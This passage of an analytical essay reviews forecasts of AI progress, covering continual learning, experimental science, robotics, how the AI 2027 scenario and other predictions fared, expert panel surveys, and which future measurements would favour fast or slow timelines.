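People disagree about whether today's methods can ever give AI this ability, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. In the same June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He now expects automated AI research to produce this ability sooner. Todd thinks finding better learning algorithms is probably itself a task with checkable results, and that AI could do it in as little as a year.

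No widely used benchmark measures this ability over months. METR times people who are new to each task, so longer time horizons don't show whether an AI is more useful in its sixth month than in its first.

TasteVal gives a little evidence about learning within a single project. In the last 10 of their 40 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Newer models evidently make better use of their own experimental results. But they do this by rereading reports and notes over a few days, and most of what an employee learns in six months never gets into a report. Better note-taking might be enough for many jobs. To find out, someone would have to leave agents in the same role for months and compare them with people who started at the same time.

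### Experimental science

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In January 2026, he thought such AI might be one to two years away, which would put most of that progress in the 2030s.

TasteVal and Anthropic's safety project both concern experiments that run on a computer and produce results in hours. In a laboratory, better judgement can reduce the number of experiments but can't make cells grow faster. Suppose a research programme needs ten experiments in a row, each lasting a year. A scientist who chose them 2.3 times as efficiently would need four or five and save about half the time. If a treatment then needed a five-year safety trial, better judgement wouldn't shorten it.

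AI could skip some experiments if it could predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from their own benchmark, giving models each experiment's description and the scores of earlier ones. Random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be, and the best models had closed about half of the gap between guessing the previous score again and that limit. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Such predictions would be worth far more in medicine than in AI research, but biologists have fewer earlier results to learn from, and each one costs more to produce.

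AI can still speed up the parts of science done on a computer, such as reading papers and analysing data. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends on how much of a project's time those tasks take up.

### Physical work by robots

Erdil forecasts laundry-folding robots in 2027, while Marcus doubts that AI will be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2029. Both could be right, because folding laundry is one repetitive task and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen involves hundreds of new ones.

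The best long-run data come from driving. At METR's estimate of 0.6 doublings a year, Tesla's software takes about five and a half years to become ten times as reliable. At one doubling every four months, a tenfold improvement takes 13 months. But driving may be a poor guide to other physical work, because it requires extreme reliability before anyone can remove the driver, whereas a robot that drops one shirt in a hundred is still useful.

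Robotic skills are hard to develop because practice is expensive and AI systems understand the physical world poorly. A company can run a million copies of a coding task at once, but each attempt at folding laundry requires a robot, a room and a pile of laundry. Simulations help where they copy the real world closely enough. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed reasoning about physical space and counting objects in an image among the weaknesses of leading systems. Robotics matters less for forecasts of TED-AI than for forecasts about the whole economy.

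### The candidates compared

| Ability | State in late 2026 | Main obstacle | Dated expectation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI experiments | 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempts | Real research seldom has a clean score | SAR in 2027 (AI Futures Project) | Good for small tasks with clear scores |
| Choosing research problems | Most models below experts | Experts disagree about what is good | Best human level in AI research within a couple of years (Patel) | Moderate that AI is behind, weak on how fast it is improving |
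| Projects lasting weeks | About a week on checkable tasks, poor papers from six days of open-ended research | Noticing and correcting mistakes without a score | Weeks-long tasks in 2027 (Anthropic) | Good for checkable work, weak for the rest |
| General office work | Most short written tasks acceptable, about 16% of freelance projects | Missing context and unclear requests | 88–97% of written tasks by 2030 (Mertens and colleagues) | Good for written tasks, moderate for whole projects |
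| Learning on the job | Models use notes, but their parameters stay fixed | Feedback takes months, and nobody has a standard test | Even odds by 2032 (Patel in 2025, since revised to sooner) | Weak |
| Experimental science | Strong on experiments that run on a computer | Slow, expensive experiments | Decades of progress within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI (Amodei) | Weak outside computing |
| Physical work by robots | Slow improvement in driving | Costly practice and little recorded data | Folding laundry at human speed in 2027 (Erdil) | Weak, and mostly from driving |

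## How earlier forecasts fared and what expert panels expect now

Many of the people and groups behind these dates have made forecasts before, and enough of those can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at benchmarks and mathematics. AI has taken over ordinary work more slowly than the boldest forecasters expected.

### Grading *AI 2027*

To grade their scenario, *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace for each numerical prediction. A pace of 1x means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5x means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI was worth that much only by October. Two months of scenario progress took about six months, a pace of roughly a third.

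In February 2026, the forecasters estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, based on a range of 58–66% from combining the categories of prediction. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse guide. In August they put the pace at 70–90%. By then they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the scenario's clearest misses, so part of the rise may come from changing which predictions they counted.

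In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Without that allowance, the transition would start between March and October 2027 if progress ran at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

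Progress has been faster than the scenario predicted on some measures and slower on others. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Revenue grew faster than predicted. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

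The blog Second Thoughts objected that uplift, or how much AI speeds up research, was at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores, data centre construction and other things only loosely related to what AI does in the real world. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that uplift is behind. They have lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year is close to their original starting point. The objection is serious because uplift drives everything that happens later in the scenario. But if METR's November estimate is right, uplift is now five months ahead of the scenario. It would have gone from far behind to ahead in nine months, partly because nobody can measure it well.

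Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors judge most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be accurate, such as personal assistants that could order a meal but struggled to find regular users. The chapter on mid-2026, in which China merges its leading AI projects, has not come true. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. As a median forecast from when they began writing, the scenario was somewhat too fast.

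### Cotra's forecast of task length

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. At the time, the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and growth at that rate would bring the longest to somewhat under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

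Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra changed her guess to more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

Her January forecast was too low. By November, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, which is around the top of her original range. But her revised forecast may be too high, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take until spring 2027. The comparison is rough because METR has had to change its tasks to measure such long horizons.

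Cotra revised her guess by so much partly because of a theory about long projects. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might assign these pieces to others, and a team of agents could then keep working on projects of any size. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

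She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Some forecasters told her this was too high. Full automation by then now looks very unlikely, but nine out of ten events given a 10% chance should not happen, so this one alone doesn't show that her estimate was too high.

### Amodei's predictions about code

Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in a year, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026).

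The prediction was wrong for the software industry as a whole. In early 2026, when the share should have been approaching 100%, developers in DX's survey put it at about 30%. At Anthropic, the share grew more slowly than predicted. The company reported more than 80% for May 2026, so reaching 90% there probably took more than a year.

In January 2026, Amodei said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027. If he meant all of the work, without engineers, the forecast is about to fail, since Claude still did none of Anthropic's research and development fully autonomously in August. But the forecast is defensible if he meant most of the work, because agents at Anthropic write, test and repair nearly all the code while people set goals and review the results.

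The January forecast can't be scored because it relies on the word "might", which could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. A month later, Amodei forecast end-to-end coding in one to two years, which means by February 2028 at the latest.

### A model that moved the wrong way

The AI Futures Model has erred in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project introduced it in December 2025 with a forecast for full coding automation three to five years later than that of the model behind *AI 2027*. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding.

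That assumption now looks wrong. METR's November figures imply that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress by 1.7x. In August, the forecast chance of such a speed-up was less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings. The miss could be bad luck, since about one in 25 events with a 4% chance should happen, but that is less likely because it concerned the same assumption that in December had pushed the dates later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and couldn't reach a firm conclusion. The 1.7x estimate, and therefore the miss, is also provisional because it depends on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration.

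### Benchmarks and mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared several sets of group forecasts about AI with what happened. In 2022 it held a tournament for experts in several fields and for superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

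*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, gives the probabilities that forecasters assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts assigned 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. Any one result could be due to chance, but all three were higher than the forecasters expected.

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The table compares two LEAP forecasts with others from the same period.

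| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
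| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's respondents, around the end of 2024 | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | The same respondents | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | The same respondents | 62% | 82% |

The LEAP experts did not expect AI to score 33% on the programming test until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The score is a noisy measure because it amounts to 5 problems out of 15, but the five-year forecast was still far off.

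The last three rows suggest that forecasters can do well when predicting only one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls the medians mostly good, with Cybench as the exception. But some respondents benefited from newer information. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model gave a median FrontierMath forecast that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024, while people who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers.

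Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026, some 28 years earlier. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked a looser question, about AI solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem. *Wave 2* (2025) reports on that survey of 277 experts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the forecast as a 60% chance by 2040. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027.

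Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that language models are enough, did worse than the panels at forecasting the breakthrough in mathematics. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it in July 2025, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks famous predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were too fast:

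- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Amodei made his prediction about 90% of code.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But three of the four failed predictions were about AI doing people's work, while the successful one was about a test score. An analysis of an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found a similar split. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

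Revenue has been an exception recently. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons why his early benchmark forecasts were too low. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was a similar compromise. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points next year will guess far too low.

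He suggests correcting company leaders' predictions in the other direction, so that a forecast of six months becomes six to eighteen. Amodei's prediction of 90% roughly fits this rule at Anthropic, but not in the rest of the industry, where the wait has already been longer.

Forecasts of the Automated Coder milestone could be wrong in either direction. The milestone requires AI to have technical skill, which forecasters have tended to underestimate. It also requires a company to prefer the AI to its own engineers, which is more like the developments that forecasters predicted too early.

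### What expert panels expect now

| Group and date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% success on software tasks that take a person at least 8 hours | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2028 |
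| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |

The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

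The 2050 median assumes that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. On the same assumption, their median answers put a 25% chance before about 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. If these medians are treated as one person's forecast, the overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project gives a similar milestone, TED-AI, a 35–65% chance before 2028.

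The panel's forecast for eight-hour tasks already looks too late. The 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in April 2026 and needs about 1.4 doublings to reach eight hours. That would take six months at the rate since 2023, or less than ten months at the slower rate since 2019. Either would put the milestone years before the experts' median. This is only a moderate reason to suspect that their AGI date is too late as well, because the AGI question also covers law, management and every other office job.

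LEAP has also asked about entry-level hiring in technology. In late 2025, about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies had a year of experience or less, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AGI forecasts on the forecasting platform Metaculus have gone from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for a version of the question requiring robotics. It puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s as of early 2026. It also cautions that nobody can check how well calibrated such long-range forecasts are, because hardly any have resolved.

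### How wording moves a median by decades

Both researcher forecasts in the table come from the same survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the definitions. One forecast is for when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other is for when the same will be true of every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second event shouldn't come later than the first, yet its median is 69 years later. One plausible explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people picture a judge or a nurse and consider whether society would accept a replacement, although the question concerns only what machines could do.

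The survey also asks some people how likely the event is within a given number of years, and others how many years it will take for the event to reach a given probability. Sarma and colleagues say such differences in framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

Researchers then have to combine the answers into one curve. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers before combining them, and both steps involve judgement. When opinion is divided, the combined median can be very unstable. For example, if half the respondents are sure that AGI will arrive around 2030 and the other half are sure of around 2100, the average probability is about 50% for every year in between, and a few people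 changing sides could move the median by decades.

Survey results depend partly on who is included. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, so it isn't obvious which group's forecasts are more reliable.

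LEAP's 2025 report misstated one of its forecasts. It gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into weeks. But the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose that description at the end of 2030. If every respondent had been certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, the result would also have been 23%, even though none of them expected most panellists to call progress rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

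### Why surveys lag behind events

Large surveys take a long time to publish. Grace and colleagues collected their answers in October 2023, before coding agents were in wide use, and the journal version appeared two years later. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described this survey as the most recent large survey of experts. AI Impacts ran the next one in December 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but by about then AI had already solved the kind of mathematical problem that respondents had not expected it to solve until the 2050s.

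LEAP publishes much faster, but its members change their minds slowly. Nine months after the first survey, it asked again how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

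That survey closed on 11 May, six months before METR published its findings about Anthropic. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. The panel's median of 2050 predates the evidence that changed several prominent forecasters' minds, so it can't show whether that evidence would persuade most experts.

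## What evidence would support or undermine the forecasts

METR's findings about Anthropic changed some forecasters' minds but not others'. Both reactions can be reasonable, because how much a result should change a forecaster's mind depends on how likely the result was under each view and how likely the forecaster thought each view was beforehand.

### What makes an observation informative

Suppose someone gives the fast forecasts and the slower ones even odds. They judge that Anthropic's faster progress has a 60% chance of lasting through 2027 if the fast forecasts are right, and a 20% chance if the slower ones are. The rule for combining these numbers is

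new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under the fast view / chance under the slower view)

Suppose a reader gives the fast view a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the faster progress is 60% likely to last if that view is right and 20% likely if it is wrong. The reader's probability for the fast view then rises to 75% if the faster progress lasts and falls to 33% if it doesn't. Someone who started at 10% would reach only 25% after the favourable result, which is one reason the same report can persuade one reader and not another.

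A result that both sides expect gives no reason to favor either forecast. Claude already writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, and hardly anyone would be surprised if the share reached 99%. Repeating a measurement also adds less evidence than making a new, independent one. Two independent results, each three times as likely under the fast view as under the alternative, would raise the probability of the fast view from 50% to 90%. Two charts drawn from the same capabilities index would raise it less because they are not independent.

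Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast AI progress in 2025, which he said might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. The best model had reached a little over 2 hours by then, which counted against the fastest scenarios. Greenblatt could draw that conclusion because the 8-hour figure was specific enough to check.

Without such a figure, people can explain away almost any evidence. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kept happening at a workshop of researchers, forecasters and officials. One side would point to models' trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, and the other would call it a software problem that better tools would soon fix. The paper describes four ways that the automation of AI research could go.

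| Pattern | Share of research tasks that AI does | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Approaches 100% | Keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Levels off early, because each improvement gets harder |
| Fixed bottleneck | Stops at the tasks AI can't do | Depends on how fast people do those tasks |
| Expanding work | High for today's tasks, but people keep finding new ones | Possibly very fast |

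At first, a rise in the share of research led by AI fits all four patterns. Telling them apart would require a company to report the pace of progress alongside that share, and to measure the share both on a fixed list of tasks and on the work its staff currently do.

### Tests that forecasters have set themselves

The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's blog post, makes nearly the opposite forecast, that AI will not have fully automated AI research by the end of that year. Suppose the fast view gives an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and a slower view gives it 10%. If the two views start out equally likely, the arrival of an SAR in 2027 would raise the probability of the fast view to 86%, and its absence would lower it to 31%. A missed date would weaken the fast view but not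 rule it out, and one of the extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues already gives mid-2028.

The sceptic's other prediction, that AI won't be "meaningfully" improving itself, will be harder to settle, because AI already helps build its successors and people disagree about how much help is meaningful.

Cotra offers a stricter test of the feedback loop. Her naive extrapolation from November 2026 leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If Anthropic is still progressing at about twice its old rate in November 2027, the acceleration hasn't compounded. A straight-line forecast of an SAR could still be correct in that case, because it requires only that the present rate continue.

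*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that sometime in 2026 or 2027 growth in task length will fall back from about tenfold a year, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. The rate reported in November was still about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown has about a year left to appear.

In a Redwood Research article, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if Claude Mythos Preview had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Kwa guessed in July that AI would double the overall pace of research once it made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which he thought could happen within a year or so. A trustworthy measurement of a productivity gain above 3x at Anthropic would therefore support METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, while a gain near 1.5x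 would suggest that the main causes were hiring, chips or better training methods.

Asking people how many times as productive they are with AI is a poor way to measure productivity gains from AI. Tadepalli suspects that researchers who say they are 12 times as productive wouldn't say they are 1,100% more productive, though the two figures are equivalent. He prefers a question OpenAI asked its researchers about what they would give up to use the company's best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount.

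He converts these answers into a speed-up by assuming that working s times as fast is worth about as much as having s² times as many people. Being willing to give up 40% of the headcount therefore implies a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3x. By the same formula, staff whom AI made 7 times as fast should be willing to lose 98% of their colleagues to keep it, and he doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that. The 1.3x excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and people may dislike trading away colleagues even in a survey. But the question is close to the definitions of the Automated Coder (AC) and SAR, which depend on whether a company would rather lose its people or its AI, so a series of answers would show how far away those milestones are.

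### Observations for 2027 and 2028

In the table, "missing abilities" is the view that skill beyond coding depends on things current methods lack, and "slow adoption" is the view that organisations will limit AI's effects. Where a cell names no forecaster, the threshold is an illustrative value between what the two sides would probably expect, and no forecaster has committed to it.

| Observation | Result that favours the fast view | Result that favours a slower view | Who could collect it, and when |
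|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace on its capabilities index, relative to the period before October 2025 | Above 3x | Below 1.3x (missing abilities) | Anthropic or METR, November 2027 |
| Pace at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, relative to each company's pace in 2025 | Both above 1.5x | Neither above 1.2x (missing abilities) | Epoch AI, end of 2027 |
| 50% time horizon on a new set of tasks lasting weeks | Above 350 hours | Below 200 hours (missing abilities) | METR, December 2027 |
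| Uplift in a randomised trial with current agents, by value of work | Above 2x | Below 1.3x (slow adoption) | METR or a large software company, mid-2027 |
| Share of test-passing code that maintainers accept, relative to human code | Above 90% | Below 60% (slow adoption) | METR and open-source projects, late 2027 |
| Number of engineers at leading AI companies | Falls by a quarter while research spending grows | Still growing (slow adoption) | Company filings and job data, end of 2028 |
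| Epoch AI's own tasks done to its employee standard | At least half | One or none (missing abilities) | Epoch AI, end of 2027 |
| Headcount that researchers would give up for the best AI instead of GPT-5.2 | Above 90% | Below 50% (either) | AI companies, twice a year |
| SAR | Arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect | Absent at the end of 2027, as *My AI Predictions for 2027* has it (either) | AI companies and outside evaluators, January 2028 |
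| Revenue of the leading AI company in 2027 | Grows at least 5x, the low end assumed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Grows less than 3x (slow adoption) | Company accounts, early 2028 |

The index thresholds are the ends of the range that wouldn't have surprised METR. If the pace stays at about 2x, the forecast dates for an SAR become more believable. That wouldn't make the feedback loop more believable, because a delayed gain from reinforcement learning would also produce a steady, steeper line.

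An acceleration at other companies would be ambiguous too, because a training method that spread through the industry could also cause it. AI would be the more likely explanation if each company sped up soon after its own staff got much better agents. Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier as evidence against AI uplift being decisive, because a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. That assumes its internal models were weaker, which outsiders can't check.

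A 40-hour task-length horizon in November 2026 would reach about 490 hours by December 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 145 hours if it doubled every seven months. METR would need tasks well beyond 30 hours to distinguish between these growth rates.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. For AC, the informative comparison is between AI alone and people with AI, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI. If adding an engineer stops improving the results, the company is close to not needing one for those tasks.

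A fall in engineering hiring at AI companies would support the fast view more strongly than continued growth would undermine it. Companies could keep recruiting engineers for a while even if AC arrived, and Toner and colleagues warn that a company could sideline its staff before its hiring changed. Suppose continued growth has a 70% chance under the fast view and a 95% chance under a slower one. Seeing that growth would lower the probability of the fast view only from 50% to 42%. If a fall of a quarter has perhaps a 15% chance under the fast view and a 1% chance under the slower one, seeing it would raise the probability from 50% to 94%. Toner and colleagues suggest watching for a company that lays off junior research engineers while it hires research scientists, which would be an earlier sign.

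Revenue growth also becomes harder to interpret at high levels. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the industry's revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in the part of 2026 he covered. Another tenfold rise would take it past $1 trillion, so growth below 10x would be unsurprising under any forecast. OpenAI's revenue is already reportedly $20 billion short of an earlier projection, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

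Work that is hard to check matters most for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Besides tests like Epoch AI's, researchers can give an agent a real project and closely study what happens. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one manual intervention, which they considered avoidable. One such success can refute a claim that AI is unable to do something, but it is little evidence of how often AI would succeed.

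Toner and colleagues also want someone to track how many examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and whether that number falls as AI takes over more AI research. This measurement bears directly on the missing-abilities view. If the number stays high while research speeds up, AI companies could automate their own research and still have to collect data slowly in every other field.

### What could leave the dispute unsettled

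A second assessment of Anthropic in 2027 could establish whether the faster pace has lasted, but the cause could remain in dispute if the company again redacted the evidence about it.

Researchers may also run out of useful tests. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in four levels, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting strategy. In January they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. TasteVal now covers part of the third, having ideas. Realistic tests of strategy would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which companies keep private. If companies published them, the answers could end up in training data.

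Trials of uplift may stay inconclusive for as long as the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it.

Forecasters can also change their thresholds, as Kokotajlo did in the AI Futures Project's April update when he shortened the tasks an automated coder must complete. Anyone who revises a threshold after seeing results should also score their forecasts against the old one.

A deliberate slowdown would make the forecasts hardest to judge. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume there won't be a substantial one, so if governments or companies paused development in mid-2027 and no SAR arrived that year, the forecasts would be untested. On a smaller scale, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). To allow for slowdowns, forecasters could also predict the score on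 a capabilities index at which an SAR will appear, which people could check whenever AI systems reached that score.

Trials and maintainers' reviews could continue during a pause, because they use existing models. A pause would also make the slow-adoption view easier to test. If models stopped improving but ordinary firms kept getting more productive for years, the later gains would have to come from firms learning to use the models they already had.

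### Proposals for disclosure and outside measurement

Toner and colleagues found that the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and that the first transparency laws for advanced AI don't focus on it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to fill the gap. They think a company could fairly easily report how many researchers it has, how it divides computing power between activities, and what share of its research spending goes to computing power. Software that records how researchers divide their time would take more effort.

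The share of a company's research budget spent on computing power and its research headcount can each be misleading on their own. The share would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. A rising share together with a falling headcount would be much better evidence of automation.

Two of these measures would also help with the argument over Anthropic. Tadepalli calculates that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast from that alone. A yearly figure for this computing power would therefore show how much of the acceleration it could explain. Records of how researchers spend their time would narrow Kwa's estimate of uplift.

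Companies will want to keep some of this evidence from competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. But totals would not show whether one company was pulling ahead, which is much of what forecasters want to know.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says that Anthropic already reports measures of its contributors' productivity, AI's role in development and staff's ability to oversee agents. It adds that nobody has specified what level of these measures should count as too much automation. Staff surveys would be easy to improve. METR has recommended larger samples, finer answer choices and different framing, and Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long people spent on it, and how large senior figures such as Jared Kaplan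 think the speed-up is.

Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate, and readers could tell whether an evaluator was careful or merely friendly to the developer. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

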